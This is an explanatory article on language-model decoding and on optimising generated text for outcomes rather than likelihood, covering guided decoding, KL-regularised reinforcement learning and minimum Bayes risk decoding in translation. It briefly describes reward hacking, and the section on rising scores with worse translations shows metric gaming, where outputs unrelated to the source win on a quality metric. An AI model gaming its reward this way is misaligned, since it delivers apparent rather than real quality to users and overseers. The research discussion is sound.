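# Text generators optimised for the outcome of the text instead of its likelihood

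## Likelihood, decoding and the value of a finished text

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Chatbots, machine translators and coding assistants produce text by running such a model repeatedly, adding one token each time. Developers normally train the model to give high probability to text that people have written, then have it generate text to which it assigns high probability. Outcome-optimised generation instead ranks a text by what happens once it is complete, such as whether the translation is accurate, how good a deal the negotiator gets, whether the program runs, or whether the user's problem is solved.

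The two standards often agree, because people mostly write to achieve something, and a model that imitates them inherits some of their success. They differ where the usual thing to write is not the thing that works best. Engineers can optimise for the outcome in two ways. They can change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, by reinforcement learning, which is training driven by scores instead of examples. Or they can leave the weights alone and use a prediction of the outcome to influence the choice of each token. Most leading language models now go through reinforcement learning after their likelihood training (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Q♯*). Nearly every outcome-optimised system therefore starts from a model trained for likelihood, and that model usually stays in the mathematics as a reference.

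### The probability of a text

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a text of $T$ tokens. The model supplies a probability for each token given everything before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

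Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights, $\theta$, to make this product as large as possible for the texts in the training data. In practice the training program minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.2 adds 1.61. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 80 per cent of the people in the training conversations accepted the first offer in some situation, a perfectly trained model gives acceptance a probability of 0.8 there, whether or not those people did well by accepting.

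### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's output probabilities into words. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the most probable token after a sentence ending in "I start a pot of" is "coffee".

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the path through B has probability 0.36. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this early pruning of good sequences as the method's main weakness. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping a small number of partial texts. As *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020)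 describes it, the decoder extends each partial text with every token in the vocabulary at each step, scores the results, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the example above, a beam search that keeps two partial texts finds the path through B.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature setting can first sharpen or flatten these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Two common variants exclude improbable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

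These methods look like a collection of unrelated tricks, but Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive greedy decoding and the sampling methods from one problem. At each step the decoder chooses a probability distribution $q$ over tokens to maximise

$$\sum_v q(v)\, s(v) - \lambda\, \Omega(q)$$

where $s(v)$ is the model's own score for token $v$, $\Omega$ is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda = 0$ all the probability goes to the top token, which is greedy decoding. If $\Omega$ penalises concentration (technically, if it is negative entropy), the solution is ordinary sampling with $\lambda$ as the temperature. Restricting $q$ to a subset of tokens then gives top-k and top-p. Their illustration uses three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0. Greedy decoding always takes the first, and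 sampling at temperature 1 takes them with probabilities of about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035.

The only measure of quality in the formula is $s$, which comes from the model. Nothing in the formula depends on how the text ends or on what a reader does with it. Beam search considers longer stretches of text, but it also compares them by probability. Better search through the model's probabilities cannot supply information about success that the model did not learn in training. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* that large language models "are not designed to optimize any user-specified utility".

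### Outcomes and how to predict them

For example, a program might use a language model to negotiate, with each move treated as a single token. The program has received an offer worth 4 points. The model assigns a probability of 0.8 to accepting and 0.2 to making a counter-offer. The other side has a 0.7 chance of agreeing to the counter-offer, which would earn the program 8 points. Otherwise the other side walks away and the program earns nothing. The counter-offer is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average.

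A negotiator that decodes by likelihood always accepts the offer and scores 4 points. With plain sampling, it makes the counter-offer one time in five and averages 4.32 points. It would average 5.6 if it always made the counter-offer.

The outcome, or reward, is a number that scores a finished text or conversation. Some outcomes can be measured directly or checked by a program, such as points won or a correct answer to a sum. Others depend on human judgement, and developers then usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. The language model, seen as a rule for choosing the next token or utterance, is called the policy and written $\pi$.

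A decoder has to choose how to continue a text before the reward arrives at the end. It therefore needs a value function, which predicts the eventual outcome from the text so far. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines this value as the average reward when the unmodified model continues from a given partial text. $Q$ usually stands for the same quantity just after a candidate move. In the negotiation, $Q$ is 4 for accepting and 5.6 for countering.

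One way to estimate the value at some point in a text or conversation is to continue from there to the end many times and average the scores. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the average approximates the value. Researchers have used dialogue rollouts to choose what a bargaining program says next. Simulating at every step takes a lot of computation, and the alternative is to train a network to predict the result directly. The training data are finished texts with their scores, and every partial text inside a finished one is labelled with the final score. These labels are noisy if each prompt has only one rollout, because a good opening can still end badly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore sample several rollouts per prompt in *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*.

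Best-of-N samples $N$ complete responses from the unmodified model, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score, so it needs no prediction from partial texts. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and Finlayson, 2024) separates methods of this type, which work on partial or whole texts, from decoding algorithms that work token by token. The score determines whether such a method optimises for outcome or likelihood. The 2020 chatbot recipes include sample-and-rank, which also draws several responses but keeps the one with the highest model probability, so it remains a likelihood method. If the negotiating program instead draws four candidate moves and keeps the one with the highest $Q$, it counters whenever a counter-offer is among the four, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. This takes four draws per move, and no number of draws helps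 if the model never produces the good response.

### Training on the outcome

To build the outcome into the weights, a training program needs to know how a small change in $\theta$ would change the expected reward, $J(\theta)$. The difficulty is that the weights affect the reward only through which texts the model happens to produce. The policy-gradient method REINFORCE gets round this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which gives

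$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,(r(x,y) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The expectation over $y \sim \pi_\theta$ is an average over texts sampled from the model itself. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more probable. The reward $r(x,y)$ sets how far to move. Subtracting the baseline $b$, often the average reward, makes the move positive for better-than-usual texts and negative for worse ones. It also reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

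The formula doesn't require the reward's derivative, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, such as a compiler, a game or a person. The method is also close to ordinary training, since replacing the model's own samples with human text and setting the weight $r - b$ to 1 gives the maximum-likelihood update. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) derives a more general gradient that reduces to REINFORCE when the texts are fresh samples from the current model and there is no penalty for departing from a reference model.

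In the negotiation, with the baseline at the average of 4.32, an acceptance has a weight of −0.32. A counter-offer has a weight of +3.68 if it succeeds and −4.32 if it fails. The average weight for counter-offers is +1.28, so training gradually makes them more common, but three times in ten the counter-offer fails and a large update makes them less likely. The problem is worse for long texts, because one final score is applied to hundreds or thousands of tokens, most of which had little to do with the result. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, gave this variance and instability as a reason to leave the policy unchanged and use the value function during decoding.

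### One target, two ways to reach it

Training that pursues the reward alone tends to drift. The policy can lose fluency or abilities that the reward does not measure, or find texts that score well without being good, a failure that researchers term reward hacking. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the original model $p$. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the aim becomes

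$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Averaged over the policy's own texts, the logarithm is the KL divergence. The problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) sets out the derivation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$, and set the result to zero:

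$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives $p(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every $y$. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

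The best policy is the original model with every text reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Any text with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability. Substituting this policy into the objective shows that the highest attainable score, reward minus penalty, is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The same argument works for a single token. *Advantage Matching* (2026) carries it out with $Q$ in the place of the final reward, and for a token $a$ after the text so far, $s$, the result is

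$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a decoding method, in which the decoder adds $Q/\beta$ to the log-probability of each token, rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, and samples. A developer can therefore approach the same policy by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights until the model's own probabilities match $\pi^*$, or by guided decoding, which changes the token scores and leaves the weights as they are. Mudgal and colleagues call these two routes "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on". Retraining keeps the computation for each later response low but fixes the reward in advance. Guidance requires extra computation at every token, but the operator can change its strength, or the reward itself, without changing the language model.

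The derivation shows that reinforcement learning and guided decoding have the same target. Reinforcement learning may not fully reach it, and guided decoding is limited by the accuracy of its estimate of $Q$. Best-of-N moves in the same direction but doesn't solve the problem exactly. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, a bound that Mudgal and colleagues use in their comparisons. The bound is about 1.8 for 16 samples, so the output stays fairly close to the original model's even when $N$ is large.

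Notation varies in this literature. Mudgal et al. write $\lambda$ where this report writes $1/\beta$. Snell et al. and Liu et al. multiply the value by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means strong guidance.

### The model's own words and other people's

Computing the right $Q$ takes some care, because the answer depends on who produces the rest of the text. Suppose first that the model writes all of it. At the last token $Q$ is simply the reward. One token earlier, the best attainable score is $\beta \log Z$, as above, with $Z$ summed over the possible last tokens. Feeding that back into the same formula makes the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and repeating the step back to the present gives

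$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right) \,\middle|\, s, a\right]$$

where the average runs over completions that the original model would write. Zhou and colleagues prove this for any process in which the next state follows with certainty from the chosen action, as it does when a model adds tokens to its own text.

The quantity is higher than a plain average. If the model's later wording leads to 8 points with probability 0.7 and to none with probability 0.3, the plain average is 5.6, but with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 7.64. This is because the optimised policy also controls the later words and can almost rule out the wording that fails. Doing so incurs a KL penalty of about $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36 points, which is the gap between 7.64 and 8. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the value falls towards the plain average as $\beta$ grows, because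 departures from the original model are penalised more heavily, and rises to the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) specifies that this maximum is the best result reachable through tokens with nonzero probability under the original model.

Another speaker's replies are different because the policy cannot reweight them. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) work through the smallest case, in which the model acts, something outside it responds, and the model acts again. They first solve for the final action after each possible response. They then take the ordinary average of the resulting values, weighted by each response's probability, and use it as $Q$ for the first action. In a longer conversation, the two kinds of average alternate from the last turn back to the first.

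Treating chance events as the policy's own choices overestimates the policy's value. Zhang gives a minimal example in which a policy has only one available action, followed by a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or 0. The expected reward is one half, but the exponential formula returns about 0.62 when $\beta = 1$, as though the policy could influence the toss. In the negotiation, the 0.7 is the probability of the other side's answer, so the counter-offer is worth 5.6. Treating that answer as the model's own words would raise the value to 7.64, and with $\beta = 1$ the program would counter 91 per cent of the time instead of 55.

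The exponential average can also be difficult to estimate. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it by sampling several responses from the original model, which is simple enough when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. But Zhang points out that the estimate of $\beta \log Z$ is too low on average, and that when $\beta$ is small, the true value depends heavily on rare high rewards, which a handful of samples will often miss.

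Many guided decoders use the plain average throughout instead of the exponential. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for an objective that penalises only the KL divergence at the next token. Zhou and colleagues correctly object that the plain average does not in general solve the problem for the whole response. It scores each token as if the unguided model will write everything after it, when in fact the guidance will continue.

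### Accept or counter

For a decoder that takes the single best token instead of sampling, the rescaling does not matter, and the rule reduces to choosing the move with the highest score

$$S = \log p + \gamma Q$$

where $\gamma$, equal to $1/\beta$, sets the weight of the predicted outcome. Li and colleagues built their 2017 decoder on this score. For the negotiation it gives:

| $\gamma$ | Score for accepting | Score for countering | Highest-scoring move | Chance of countering if the program samples |
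|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | accept | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.19 | accept | 36% |
| 1 | 3.78 | 3.99 | counter | 55% |
| 2 | 7.78 | 9.59 | counter | 86% |

The choice switches from acceptance to the counter-offer when the counter-offer's extra points, weighted by $\gamma$, outweigh its lower log-probability. Acceptance is four times as probable, which gives it a lead of $\log 4 = 1.39$ in log-probability, and the counter-offer is worth 1.6 points more, so the scores are equal at $\gamma = 1.39/1.6$, or about 0.87.

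The probability term also provides a safety margin against errors in the value function. On points alone, the counter-offer is better whenever the other side's chance of agreeing exceeds 0.5. At $\gamma = 1$, the decoder departs from the usual move only when the predicted chance exceeds 0.67, so a counter-offer it makes because of a slight overestimate is still the better choice. But if the value function predicts 0.7 when the true chance is 0.4, the decoder gives up a certain 4 points for an average of 3.2. Raising $\gamma$ narrows the margin, so the right setting depends on how reliable the predictions are.

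Systems that optimise for outcomes can be compared by what outcome they optimise for, how they predict it before the text is complete, and whether they use that prediction in training or in decoding. The negotiating program optimises for points, predicts them by averaging over the other side's possible replies, and uses the prediction in decoding.

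## Machine translation: the most probable output against the most useful one

Machine translation allows an unusually exact comparison between likelihood and usefulness. A translation model computes a probability for any output. The standard test sentences come with human translations, called references, so a program can score an output by comparing it with a reference. The most common automatic score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100. It rises with the share of the output's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. BLEU is a rough substitute for a reader's judgement, and professional translators sometimes disagree with it.

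### The most probable translation is often empty

Beam search does not always find the most probable translation, so a bad translation may be the fault of the search or of the probabilities themselves. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) separated these causes with a search that is certain to find the most probable output. The program first runs beam search and takes the probability of the result as a threshold. It then works through the alternatives, raising the threshold whenever it finds a more probable complete translation. Because every added token lowers the probability of a text, the program can abandon any partial translation whose probability falls below the threshold.

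They ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set:

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8 per cent of the sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to an empty output than to any actual translation. Beam search scored well only because it missed these empty outputs.

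This can happen because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 30-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a probability of $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.0012. If the model gives a 0.2 per cent chance to ending the text at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences of over 40 tokens. A larger and better model reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8 per cent.

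Exact search still favours short translations when the empty string is banned. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. They then fixed the length at that of the human reference, and exact search scored 37.9 BLEU against 37.0 for beam search, on the 48 per cent of the test set that they used for this slower experiment. Probability was therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the right length, but it was biased towards translations that were too short. The same bias explains why a more thorough beam search can make translations worse. In an English–German example in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaks at a beam width of 10 and then falls as the outputs become too short.

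*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports a different failure in open-ended writing, where beam search produces text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a repetitive loop. The paper proposes top-p sampling, which does not try to maximise the probability of the whole text.

### One output against the whole distribution

The most probable outcome of a distribution, its mode, can be very unlike a typical outcome. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every actual sequence contains around 40 tails. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) make a similar argument about translation. They argue that the empty-translation result discredits searching for the mode, but that the model may still have learned a good deal about translation.

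They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 samples for every sentence. On the test sentences, these samples covered on average 7 to 9 per cent of the total probability for German and less than 1 per cent for the other two languages, for which little training data exists. The model thus spreads its probability over very many translations. Beam search's output appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences and fewer than a tenth of the others. The empty string never appeared for most sentences, and appeared about once in 1,000 draws for the rest. In most of the comparisons, the samples as a group matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search's output did.

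A single random sample is still a poor translation. Eikema and Aziz scored the outputs with METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference. Across the six translation directions, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sentences and beam search averaged 28.6. When they used the reference to pick the best of 30 samples, the average rose to 32.0. The samples therefore included better translations than beam search had found, but a working system has no reference to identify them.

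### Choosing the candidate that agrees with the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the samples themselves in place of the missing reference. The decoder draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ from the model and chooses the candidate $h$ with the highest average similarity to them:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)}, h\big)$$

Here $u$ is a similarity score such as METEOR, and the candidates are usually the samples themselves. In statistics, risk means expected loss, so the method minimises risk by maximising the expected score.

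Suppose that a model produces four candidates for a sentence about a late train, with these invented probabilities and similarity scores:

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to A | to B | to C | to D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train is late today | 0.09% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B: The train is delayed today | 0.10% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C: Today the train is running late | 0.07% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
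| D: (empty) | 0.12% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A search for the most probable text returns D, but minimum Bayes risk decoding returns A. A is close to both of the other real translations, while D resembles none of the other candidates. The probabilities affect this choice only through sampling, since the model draws probable translations more often and each draw counts in the average.

Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the most probable translation is a special case of this method. If $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of samples identical to $h$, which estimates the probability of $h$. Searching for the most probable translation therefore makes sense if a translation that differs from the reference by one word is worth nothing, but nobody evaluates translations that way.

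Like best-of-N, the method ranks complete texts and does not change the model's weights. The outcome it optimises is similarity to what a human translator would write, which the decoder estimates by averaging each candidate's similarity to the model's own samples. This works only to the extent that those samples resemble human translations. If most of them share a mistake, the decoder favours translations that contain it.

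In the first results, which used 30 samples and METEOR as the similarity score, minimum Bayes risk decoding beat beam search on the test sentences by about 4 points in translation into Nepali and Sinhala, but lost by 0.6 to 3.4 points in the other four directions. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that critics should judge a model as a whole distribution, but investigates why a model's most probable output can be bad and whether searching for probable text can still be useful.

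### What professional translators preferred

METEOR and BLEU reward shared wording, so they favour the most common way of putting something. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tried several similarity scores, including BLEURT, a neural network that learned from human ratings of translations. BLEURT is in effect a reward model that compares an output with a reference, and it can give a high score to a good translation in unusual words. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had nine professional translators mark the errors in the chosen translations. A major error cost 5 points and most minor errors cost 1. These are the results for English to German:

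| Output | Error score (lower is better) | BLEU | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.39 | 31.5 | −38.0 |
| Beam search | 2.03 | 34.3 | −11.5 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEU | 1.86 | 34.7 | −11.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | 29.2 | −18.7 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | 25.4 | −24.4 |

Translations produced with either version of BLEURT had significantly fewer errors than those from beam search, although they had much lower probabilities and lower BLEU scores. The gap in log-probability between beam search and version 0.2 corresponds to a factor of about 400,000 in probability. The human translation was by far the best and had the lowest probability.

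One of their German examples shows how this happens. The source sentence says that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search translated the idiom word for word as "with announcement", and the model gave that sentence a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "predictably", which the model scored at −18.1. The literal translation uses more frequent words than the correct one.

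The choice of score mattered a lot. With two other similarity measures, chrF and YiSi, the same procedure produced more errors than beam search (2.14 and 2.45). From German to English, where beam search already made few errors, BLEURT version 0.2 lowered the error score only from 0.35 to 0.27.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because comparing 1,000 samples with one another requires a million runs of BLEURT for each source sentence. Freitag and colleagues found that a random subset of 8 samples was enough to beat beam search in English-to-German translation, though only when scored by BLEURT.

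### When the score rises and the translation gets worse

When a decoder selects translations by their score on a metric, a gain on that metric is weak evidence of quality, because some translations score high due to errors in the metric. Freitag and colleagues found two cases in which the score improved while human ratings fell.

One experiment replaced the translation model with one of 93 million parameters, a quarter of the original size. Minimum Bayes risk decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, dropped from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the same decoding method had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67. The paper attributes the drop to the small model's poor candidate translations.

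Freitag and colleagues also tested ordinary best-of-N, ranking the same 1,000 samples from the larger model with COMET-QE, a metric that uses only the source sentence and the candidate. With a 2021 version of the metric, the COMET-QE score rose from 10.9 for beam search to 12.8, but the human rating fell from 4.47 to 3.44. Some of the selected translations had nothing to do with the source. The researchers suggest that comparing samples with each other guards against this, because a strange output has to resemble the other samples to win. A plain reward model scores each text alone, so a bad text can win if the model overestimates it.

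Training against a metric can expose the same kind of weakness. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses such training to analyse the metrics themselves. A universal translation is a text that a metric scores highly whatever the reference is.

Later papers study metric bias and overfitting directly, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) and *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026). *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) addresses the computation needed to generate candidates, while *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) and *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) develop new variants of the method. Researchers have also applied the method beyond translation, to summarisation and to instruction-following models.

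### Training on the score of the whole translation

Developers can train the model on the score instead of sampling and comparing outputs at every use. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave two reasons for doing so in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The first is that in maximum-likelihood training the model predicts the next word of a correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that did not occur in training. They named this problem exposure bias. The second is that likelihood training scores one word at a time, whereas BLEU scores a finished sentence.

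Their method uses REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward. Starting from random weights failed because a model that picks words at random is unlikely to get a useful reward, so they first trained the model by likelihood. Then they kept the likelihood loss for most of each sentence, had the model write only the last two or three words itself, and applied REINFORCE to those. In later rounds the model wrote more of each sentence, until REINFORCE covered all of it.

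On German–English subtitles of talks, training on the reward raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 with greedy decoding. A rival method reached 20.12 without any reward. It kept the word-by-word likelihood loss but fed the model some of its own words during training, so correcting exposure bias alone produced about four-fifths of the gain. The reward made a larger difference in headline writing, where training on it reached 16.22 on ROUGE-2, a score based on shared pairs of words. Likelihood training scored 13.01 and the rival method 12.18.

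Gains from training on one metric can fail to carry over to another. In the main experiment by Ranzato and colleagues, a model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the likelihood-trained model, while a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compared many outputs for the same sentence at once. For each source sentence $x$ with a human reference $y^{\text{ref}}$, their program samples up to 100 translations, adds the reference, and calls the resulting set $\mathcal{S}(x)$. Training then minimises the average loss over the set:

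$$\tilde{R}(\theta) = \sum_{x} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}(x)} Q(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^{\text{ref}}), \qquad Q(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The weights $Q$ add up to 1 over the set of candidates, and the loss $\Delta$ is usually the negative of a sentence's BLEU score. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more weight the more probable candidates get. "Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation" sets it to 0.005, which flattens the differences so that improbable candidates also count.

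In the paper's example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk, or expected loss, of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83. Minimum Bayes risk decoding averages scores in much the same way, but it keeps the model's probabilities fixed and uses the averages to choose an output. Minimum risk training scores the candidates against the reference translation and adjusts the model's probabilities to reduce the risk.

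The method raised a likelihood-trained model's score by up to 7.2 BLEU points on Chinese–English test sets, and by about 1.5 points on English–French and English–German. Shen and colleagues also had two people compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced which. Each preferred the newly trained model for just over half of the sentences and the likelihood-trained one for just under a quarter. The sample is small, but this evidence does not depend on BLEU, the score the training optimised.

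### Does the reward do the work?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that the reward explains such improvements. They trained a German–English model with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

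A constant reward carries no information, but it can still change the model. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. REINFORCE without a baseline raises the raw score of whichever token the model draws. Drawing the likelier token raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.1, while drawing the alternative lowers the likelier token's score by an amount proportional to 0.9. The rises are nine times as common and the falls nine times as large, so they cancel on average. But training rarely samples the same context more than a few times, and in most contexts only the small rises occur. The model therefore assigns even more probability to the token it already ranked first. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it accounts for part of the reported gains.

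Their second argument is that REINFORCE learns only from outputs the model produces, and a trained translation model rarely produces a token that it ranks low. In simulations with realistic token probabilities, the correct token became the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. But in about half of the contexts where their real model didn't rank the correct token first, it ranked that token fourth or lower. They also proved that minimum risk training, as Shen and colleagues introduced it, doesn't maximise the expected reward. In a small example with one parameter, the parameter's best value is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295.

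Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in two situations. In one, the reward training used the same collection of translated talks as the original likelihood training. In the other, the model had learned from a different collection and had to adapt to the talks. These are the BLEU scores with a beam width of 5:

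| Further training | Same data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE with BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average reward as a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the new references | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the model's probabilities more than any informative reward did but brought no improvement, so sharpening alone cannot explain the gains there. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that REINFORCE could move correct tokens up from low ranks, especially when they sampled at a higher temperature or subtracted a baseline.

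The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choshen and colleagues trained with rewards on the same text the model had already learned from, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also gained little when they did this. Rewards had a large effect where likelihood training had not prepared the model for the task. Even there, likelihood training on human references did better, so the case for rewards is strongest where people can score translations but nobody has written references. Both studies measured success with BLEU, which was also the basis of the reward, so neither shows how much a reader would have noticed. Researchers later returned to the question of whether reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already does, this time for models that solve mathematical problems.

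### When likelihood is a good guide

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) gives three general reasons why a language model's most probable outputs may not be the most useful. First, training is always imperfect, because data are finite and the training loss only approximates the real goal. Second, the texts a model handles in use may differ from its training data (distribution shift). Third, people may want something other than what the training data exemplify (utility drift), such as polite text from a model trained on the whole internet.

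They tested the account on several tasks. In one, a model extracts facts from text of the same kind as its training data, so imperfect training is the only problem. Most outputs were exactly right and had probabilities close to those of the correct answers. They recommend plain beam search in such cases. Translation added a distribution shift, and the correlation between the log-probability of the beam search outputs and their BLEU scores was −0.56. That figure compares translations of different source sentences, so it does not mean that the decoder would do better by picking the least probable candidate for each sentence. Among the five best candidates for a single sentence, the more probable ones tended to be better where the translations were already good. In writing non-toxic text, an example of utility drift, probability and success were almost uncorrelated.

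A prompt can bring likelihood and usefulness closer together without any change to the decoder. On questions about sports, a model with 530 billion parameters answered 38.9 per cent correctly with no examples, 57.3 per cent when the prompt contained example questions with answers, and 83 per cent when those examples also included the reasoning. The model also gave its answers higher probabilities as accuracy improved. But the correlation between an answer's probability and its correctness only rose from 0.09 to 0.11, so probability remained a weak sign of which answers were right.

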